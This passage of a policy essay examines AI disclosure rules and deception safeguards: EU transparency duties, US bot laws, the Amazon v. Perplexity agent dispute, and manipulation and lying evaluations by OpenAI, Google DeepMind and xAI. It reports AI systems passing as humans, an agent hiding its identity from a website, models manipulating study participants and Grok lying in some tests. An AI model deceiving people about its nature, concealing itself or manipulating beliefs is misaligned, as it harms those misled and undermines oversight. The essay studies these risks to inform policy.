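The EU applies a realism threshold in reverse, starting with a duty to disclose and removing it when the system is plainly artificial. Suppose that 20% of customers take a certain helpdesk agent for a person. A rule that applied only to agents that fool most people would exempt it, but the EU's rule covers it, because an agent that fools one customer in five is not plainly artificial. The supplier also has to show that the exception applies, so it must disclose in uncertain cases. Once the basic duty applies, it is the same for an agent that fools 90% of customers as for one that fools 20%.

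The default is attractive mainly because it imposes so little. Telling a caller that she is speaking to an AI takes one sentence, whereas a realism threshold for images can stop someone from making the picture at all. People may stop noticing the sentence, so the Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases and asks for reminders in riskier ones, such as financial advice or AI companions. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused. A notice buried in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does just calling the system an "assistant".

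#### Whom is the agent acting for?

According to the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. If the supplier can't predict when the agent will meet people, it has to instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them.

The second half of this duty may be hard to enforce. The Act only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a supplier could argue that the Commission has added a requirement. It is also unclear how far the exception for obvious AI extends. Read literally, it could exempt a robotic-sounding agent from the whole duty, even though listeners can't tell from a robotic voice who sent the agent.

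The rule doesn't cover some deception. Police can use undercover AI agents where the law authorises it. An employee who properly reviews an AI draft and sends it as their own message doesn't have to mention the AI. The rule also excludes systems that researchers develop and use only for science. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell a talking AI from a human.

The Zurich researchers might have tried to use either of the last two exclusions, since they were doing research and said they had reviewed each comment. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because they used general commercial models and the Commission warns suppliers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. Data protection law and research ethics also still apply under the research exclusion, and the strongest complaints against the Zurich team were ethical.

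### American bot laws

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

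A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the operator was trying to do. The Zurich operators deliberately misled people about the accounts' identity, but they weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election, so the law probably wouldn't have covered them even if every reader had been in California.

Several newer state laws drop the requirement of intent:

| Law, as enacted | When it applies | Intent to mislead required? |
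|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | An undisclosed online bot deceives people to make a sale or influence a vote | Yes |
| California's companion chatbot law | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human | No |
| Maine's chatbot law | A business uses AI in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | No |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | A consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | No |

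Maine's law and California's companion law set true realism thresholds, because they require disclosure once a system could pass for a person. The Turing-test results suggest that a small change in instructions can move a system across that line. A shop that told GPT-4.5 to be a helpful sales bot might have been below it, but could have crossed it by giving the bot a name and some slang. A sensible company will always disclose, which makes the threshold work much like the EU's default. Utah's rule doesn't require most businesses to judge realism, but it protects only customers who are suspicious enough to ask.

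### One voice, two phone calls

Suppose a woman in Dublin has an AI agent with a human-sounding voice that isn't copied from any specific person. On Monday it phones a restaurant and books a table for four. On Tuesday it phones a lender she owes €6,000. She has authorised it to offer up to €3,500 to settle the debt.

The voice is equally realistic in both calls, so a realism threshold would treat them alike. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of calls. In the restaurant call, it books the wrong evening, and the empty table costs the owner €60. In the lender call, it agrees to pay €1,500 more than the woman allowed. The average cost per call is 0.02 × €60 = €1.20 for the booking and 0.02 × €1,500 = €30 for the debt, which is 25 times as much.

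A more robotic voice wouldn't change either figure, but a rule requiring the agent to check with the woman before accepting any offer would help on Tuesday. The EU guidelines are a step towards such a rule, since they expect agents to disclose themselves to their own users at key steps such as authorisation and validation.

In both calls the agent should say at the start that it is an AI and whom it is calling for. A tone isn't enough. The call about the debt may also need reminders, because it is longer and more is at risk if the lender's employee misunderstands who has agreed to what. If the lender uses an AI system to answer the phone, the duty to disclose this probably doesn't begin until a person joins the call.

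This is enough for the restaurant, because the owner doesn't much care whether the woman really authorised the booking as long as somebody turns up. The lender has a harder problem, because a fraudster's agent can also say truthfully that it is an AI and then falsely that it is calling for her. If the employee believes it, the fraudster may learn how much she owes and where she lives. Disclosing the AI doesn't prevent this, so the lender needs proof of authority, just as it would from a human debt adviser.

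The American laws mostly would not apply to either call. California's bot law covers online accounts, not telephone calls. Maine's protects consumers from businesses' chatbots, but here a consumer's agent is calling a business. The federal consent rule for artificial voices mainly protects mobile and home lines.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Agents also deal with websites, where there may be no person to deceive. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. When the assistant shops on Amazon, Amazon's servers receive requests from the customer's browser, much as they would if the customer were clicking.

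Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent could identify itself with a user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity declined to give its assistant a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

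In March 2026 the trial court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' permission made no difference to the judge because Amazon hadn't given its own. The federal appeals court paused the order about a week later and threw it out on August 4.

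*Tool or Intruder?*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), describes the appeals court's reasoning. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took that to mean a person. It considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court therefore reasoned that the customer accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

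The ruling depends on how Comet works and doesn't give agents a general right to pass as people. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms as a contract. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as FindLaw reports, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

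Amazon then amended its complaint against Perplexity. The new version, reported on September 21, relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had also just blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

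Measuring realism would be pointless here, because an agent that works through the customer's own browser looks like a customer even if nobody tried to make it humanlike. The EU's duty probably wouldn't apply to the shopping itself either, because it protects people and the agent is dealing with a shop's server.

Amazon has legitimate reasons, such as catching thieves, to want to know when software is using an account. But it also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is a commercial objection. If agents must identify themselves and shops can then block them for any reason, honest agents will lose customers to those that hide. The appeals court thought the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". A legislature could require agents to identify themselves but limit the grounds on which a dominant shop can block them.

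### Checking credentials instead of appearances

A verified credential is harder to fake than a user-agent string, which any program can falsify. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets, and a proposed version for businesses, could hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity and permissions.

For the call to the lender, it could work like this:

1. The woman uses her wallet to issue a signed statement that this agent may discuss her loan and settle it for up to €3,500, until Friday.
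2. The agent sends the statement to the lender through a secure link before the negotiation starts.
3. The lender's software checks the signature, which would no longer match if anybody had changed the amount or the date.
4. It also checks that she hasn't withdrawn her permission, and that the agent presenting the statement is the one she named.

If the agent then agrees to pay €5,000, the lender can see that the agent has exceeded its authority. This check works whether the agent sounds like a person, a satellite navigation system or the woman herself, and it would also work for a human adviser. She might not want the lender to see her maximum, since the lender would then have no reason to accept less. A better system would reveal only whether a proposed deal is within her limit.

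A valid credential doesn't make an agent honest or competent. The woman's agent could still lie about her income, or a fraudster could trick it into sending the money to the wrong account. Stolen wallets would also be a problem. Most restaurants won't install software to check who is booking a table, and they shouldn't have to when a mistake costs €60.

Credentials are also useless against an agent that claims to be an ordinary person, because nobody expects ordinary people to have a credential showing that they're human. Reddit could ask its users to prove that they are human, and some systems aim to do this without revealing who the user is. That might have kept out some of the Zurich accounts, but the researchers could have verified the accounts themselves before letting the models use them. Verification would also exclude people who can't or won't prove they are human, including some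 who came to the forum because they could talk about a rape there without giving their names.

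## Should safeguards follow a system's capacity to deceive instead?

A developer could test how often a system gives people false beliefs or gets them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and tighten safeguards as that rate rises, regardless of how realistic the output is. An agent that admits to being software can still deceive a lender about whom it works for, and a plain email can trick someone into emptying a bank account. Under this approach, a text chatbot that persuaded people to hand over their savings would face stricter limits than a video generator whose clips nobody believed.

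Testing a system's capacity to deceive replaces the harm model's guess about the probability of belief with a measurement. It doesn't measure the harm done by a false belief, or by a fake that everyone knows is fake. Even a perfect test of deception would leave out 60 of the 80 units of harm from the sexual image in that example.

AI developers have tried versions of this approach, but they have mostly measured persuasion, which includes honest argument as well as deception.

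### OpenAI tracked persuasion and then stopped

When OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, it tracked four risks under its Preparedness Framework: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in the last three, but it thought people could use Sora's videos for impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money or access). It responded mainly by restricting the likenesses of well-known people and adding provenance marking.

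Four months later OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", but did not specify which ones they fail. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and cited its work on provenance standards and legislation.

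The damage criterion alone would exclude most fraud. The deepfake video call at Arup cost the company about US$25 million, so it would take 8,000 frauds of that size to reach US$200 billion.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly depend on what a customer is doing rather than on how persuasive the model is.

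The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's first framework had set its highest persuasion threshold at content that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't kept persuasion as a "research category". This is the stronger complaint, because OpenAI created those categories for capabilities that don't meet its tracking criteria but might still contribute to severe harm.

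OpenAI's two image-model cards from 2026 follow the revised framework. Neither treats persuasion as a tracked risk or reports a test of whether people believe the images. For Images 2.5, OpenAI did adapt its biology and cybersecurity tests by having the model draw its answers as pictures.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and the EU code

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The wording in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has three parts:

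- The model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts.
- It does so over the course of people's interactions with it.
- The likely result is additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. When a model reaches a lower alert threshold, staff and experts assess how close it is to the main one. If a model reaches the main threshold, the company must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get internal approval before releasing the model to the public. Possible safeguards include monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks for users.

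Google DeepMind expects this kind of harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks social defences could counter it. For that reason it does not require very costly security for the model, though it keeps the threshold. It may also consider whether a rival has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. If every developer reasoned this way, safeguards could weaken as manipulative models became common.

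The second part of the definition excludes most of the deepfakes that realism rules are meant to cover. For example, an employee who watches a fake video of a director never interacts with the model that made it. The threshold also doesn't tighten safeguards gradually, as the proposal would, because manipulation still has only one level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for some weapons risks and for misalignment, but not for manipulation.

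The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The AI Act also bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out that both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Manipulation defined this way is difficult to test for, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model is capable of it.

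### How a manipulation test works

Researchers instead look for small changes in belief and behaviour. A typical trial has five steps:

1. Participants rate their opinion on a topic from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to an AI group or a control group.
3. The AI group chats with a model that has secret instructions to argue for one side. The control group reads cards that argue for one side.
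4. Everyone rates their opinion again and gets a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment.
5. The researchers compare the two groups and check whether the difference reaches the alert threshold.

For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 421 people in the UK chatted with a model that was told to persuade them and had a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Another 189 read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were not close to the alert threshold.

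Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This means that the odds of changing one's mind (the number of people who did divided by the number who didn't) were at most 3.6 times as high in the AI group as in the control group. The card doesn't specify what ratio would have triggered the alert. Google has since released the more capable Gemini 4 models, which may exceed 3.6.

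An odds ratio can be hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. Suppose the cards change 20% of people's minds. The odds are then 20/80, or 0.25, and multiplying them by 3.6 gives 0.9, which means the AI changes 47% of people's minds. If the cards change only 2%, the same ratio means the AI changes about 7%. A regulator would probably care much more about an AI that changes an extra 27 minds per hundred than one that changes an extra five.

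A trial of this size can also miss gradual increases. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% between two models. The newer of the two Gemini models could therefore be more manipulative, even though the difference between them wasn't significant.

xAI uses a much cheaper test with no human participants. In the game MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small Grok model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model didn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. But a model could be bad at this game and still be good at persuading a worried pensioner to move her savings.

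### What the large studies found

The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is much larger than the company's test for a single release, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. It covered public policy, investment and health supplements. About a third of the participants read cards. The rest were split about evenly between two versions of Gemini 3 Pro that had the same kind of hidden goal. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises, and the other had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

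The researchers measured whether people strengthened an opinion, switched sides, agreed to take a step such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser, or committed money. The table compares each version against the cards and shows only statistically significant differences.

| Topic | Told to manipulate | Given only a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on three of four measures | More effective on the same three |
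| Investment | More effective on three of four measures | More effective on the same three |
| Health supplements | More people switched sides | Fewer people strengthened their opinion |

Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its policy messages when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't, but it was about equally effective on policy either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, though they may not have caused it. A developer therefore can't estimate how much a model influences people just by counting the manipulative tactics in its messages.

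The result also suggests that much of the influence came from ordinary argument. In large experiments cited by Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the number of facts in a model's messages affected persuasion more than personalisation or the model's size did. Lin and colleagues found that AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, so the evidence on personalisation is mixed. In other studies cited by Akbulut and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than political consultants or people with a financial incentive to succeed.

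A message full of factual claims can still mislead, because some of the claims may be false or the model may leave out facts that hurt its case. A developer who trains a model only to change people's minds could end up rewarding it for making more claims, whether or not they are true. Persuasiveness and accuracy therefore need separate tests.

### Can a test separate deception from honest persuasion?

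None of these trials directly measured false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. By this measure, a chatbot that persuaded smokers to quit could look as dangerous as one that persuaded them to buy a useless cure.

A better test of deception would ask people questions with known answers before and after they talk to a model. In an invented example, 30 out of 100 borrowers wrongly believe they can repay a loan early without a fee. After talking to one model, 60 believe it, and after talking to another, only 10 do. Both models changed many people's minds, but only the first misled them. This method would work well for fees and medical facts, but less well for political opinions or for half-truths that mislead people without making any of their answers wrong.

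Another option is to base safeguards on how a model influences people. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind contrasts a model that gives people facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to pressure them into a harmful choice. But a doctor who truthfully warns a smoker about lung cancer also appeals to fear, and software that flags every frightening message would count that warning as manipulation.

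Developers can also test whether a model will lie or manipulate. xAI gives a model a reason to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of these tests, compared with 43% for Grok 4. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade users when asked to promote conspiracy theories. These tests help developers decide what a model should refuse to do, but they don't measure whether people believe what the model says.

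### Other objections to a capacity rule

**The result depends on the audience, the setting and the choice of control.** In Akbulut and colleagues' study, Gemini was most effective on investment and least effective on health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. The health cards used as a control were unusually persuasive, which made the AI look weaker by comparison. They may have been so persuasive because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

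Defenders can reply that developers should test models in the places and high-stakes settings where people will use them, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend. That is feasible for a debt adviser sold only in Ireland, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. A customer can also change the model's instructions after the test. In the Turing-test experiment, instructing GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled how often people chose it as the human.

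Trials may also miss the people at greatest risk. A typical online participant discussing an invented supplement may be much harder to manipulate than a widower who has talked to the same AI companion every night for a year. Researchers can't simply recruit vulnerable people and try to exploit them, and King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to study more sensitive situations ethically.

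**Human trials are slow and expensive.** OpenAI argues that frequent releases require tests that can keep up, which favours automated ones. Google DeepMind deals with the gap between regular tests by setting an alert threshold low enough that, if one model falls below it, no later model should pass the main threshold before the next test. It has also published its study materials so that other developers don't have to design a trial from scratch. But its published trials cover only text conversations. King says that images, audio, video and agents come next, so this method can't yet replace realism rules for the media those rules were designed for.

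**A model's overall score isn't enough to decide how to treat a single output.** A highly persuasive model can write both scams and condolence letters. Refusing every request that might influence someone would block charity appeals, advertisements and most political speech.

A capacity threshold can still help a developer decide how closely to monitor a model and whether to verify its users. The developer needs another rule to decide whether the model should draw a senator in handcuffs. Using separate rules for these decisions is sensible, but it means a capacity threshold can't fully replace rules about realism, likeness or context.

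### Comparing four triggers

The table below compares realism, likeness without consent, context of use and capacity to deceive as triggers for stricter safeguards. It uses four cases:

- **Fraud video:** A photorealistic copy of a company's director orders an urgent payment.
- **Satire:** A photorealistic parody of a senator appears on a well-known satire page.
- **Sexual image:** Someone posts a photorealistic nude of a real woman without her consent, clearly labelled as AI-generated.
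- **Undisclosed agent:** A chatbot on a health forum claims to be a nurse and recommends a supplement.

A trigger gets 2 if it would restrict the harmful cases or leave the satire alone, 1 if the result depends on details that someone could easily change or that the person applying the rule may not know, and 0 if it gives the wrong result. The scores are rough judgements and assume that capacity to deceive is measured in the setting where people encounter the output.

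| Trigger | Fraud video | Satire | Sexual image | Undisclosed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 2 | 0 | 1: misses a recognisable drawing | 1: depends on the persona |
| Likeness without consent | 1: misses an invented official | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Context of use | 1: the generator may not know the purpose | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacity to deceive | 2 | 1: depends on viewers seeing the page's name | 0 | 2 |

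Adding up the scores would be misleading, because it would treat a blocked joke as just as serious as a sexual image that humiliates someone. The zeros are more informative. A likeness rule can avoid its zero on satire by exempting parody, though someone then has to judge the context. Capacity to deceive scores zero on the sexual image, and better measurement can't fix that, because the image harms the woman even if it deceives nobody.

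Existing capacity thresholds would do worse than the table suggests. Google DeepMind's threshold would miss the fraud video because the victim doesn't interact with the model. It would also miss the fake nurse unless the model could cause harm on a severe scale, and one bad supplement recommendation is far below that scale.

Context of use is the best basis for safeguards, but only if somebody knows the context. The operator of the fake nurse knows where it is posting, but the provider of a video generator may know only that a user wants a man in a suit to talk about a bank transfer. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its Sora card, writing that trying to prevent "every form of contextually problematic content" would be neither practical nor advisable.

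Developers can combine triggers based on what they know at each stage. Before releasing a model, they can measure its capacity to deceive. Later, they can check whether a request involves a real person's likeness and whether the finished video looks realistic. If the video of the man in the suit looks real, the generator could add a watermark and ask the user whether he has agreed to appear. The bank that receives the payment request knows the most about the context, and it can phone the company before sending any money.
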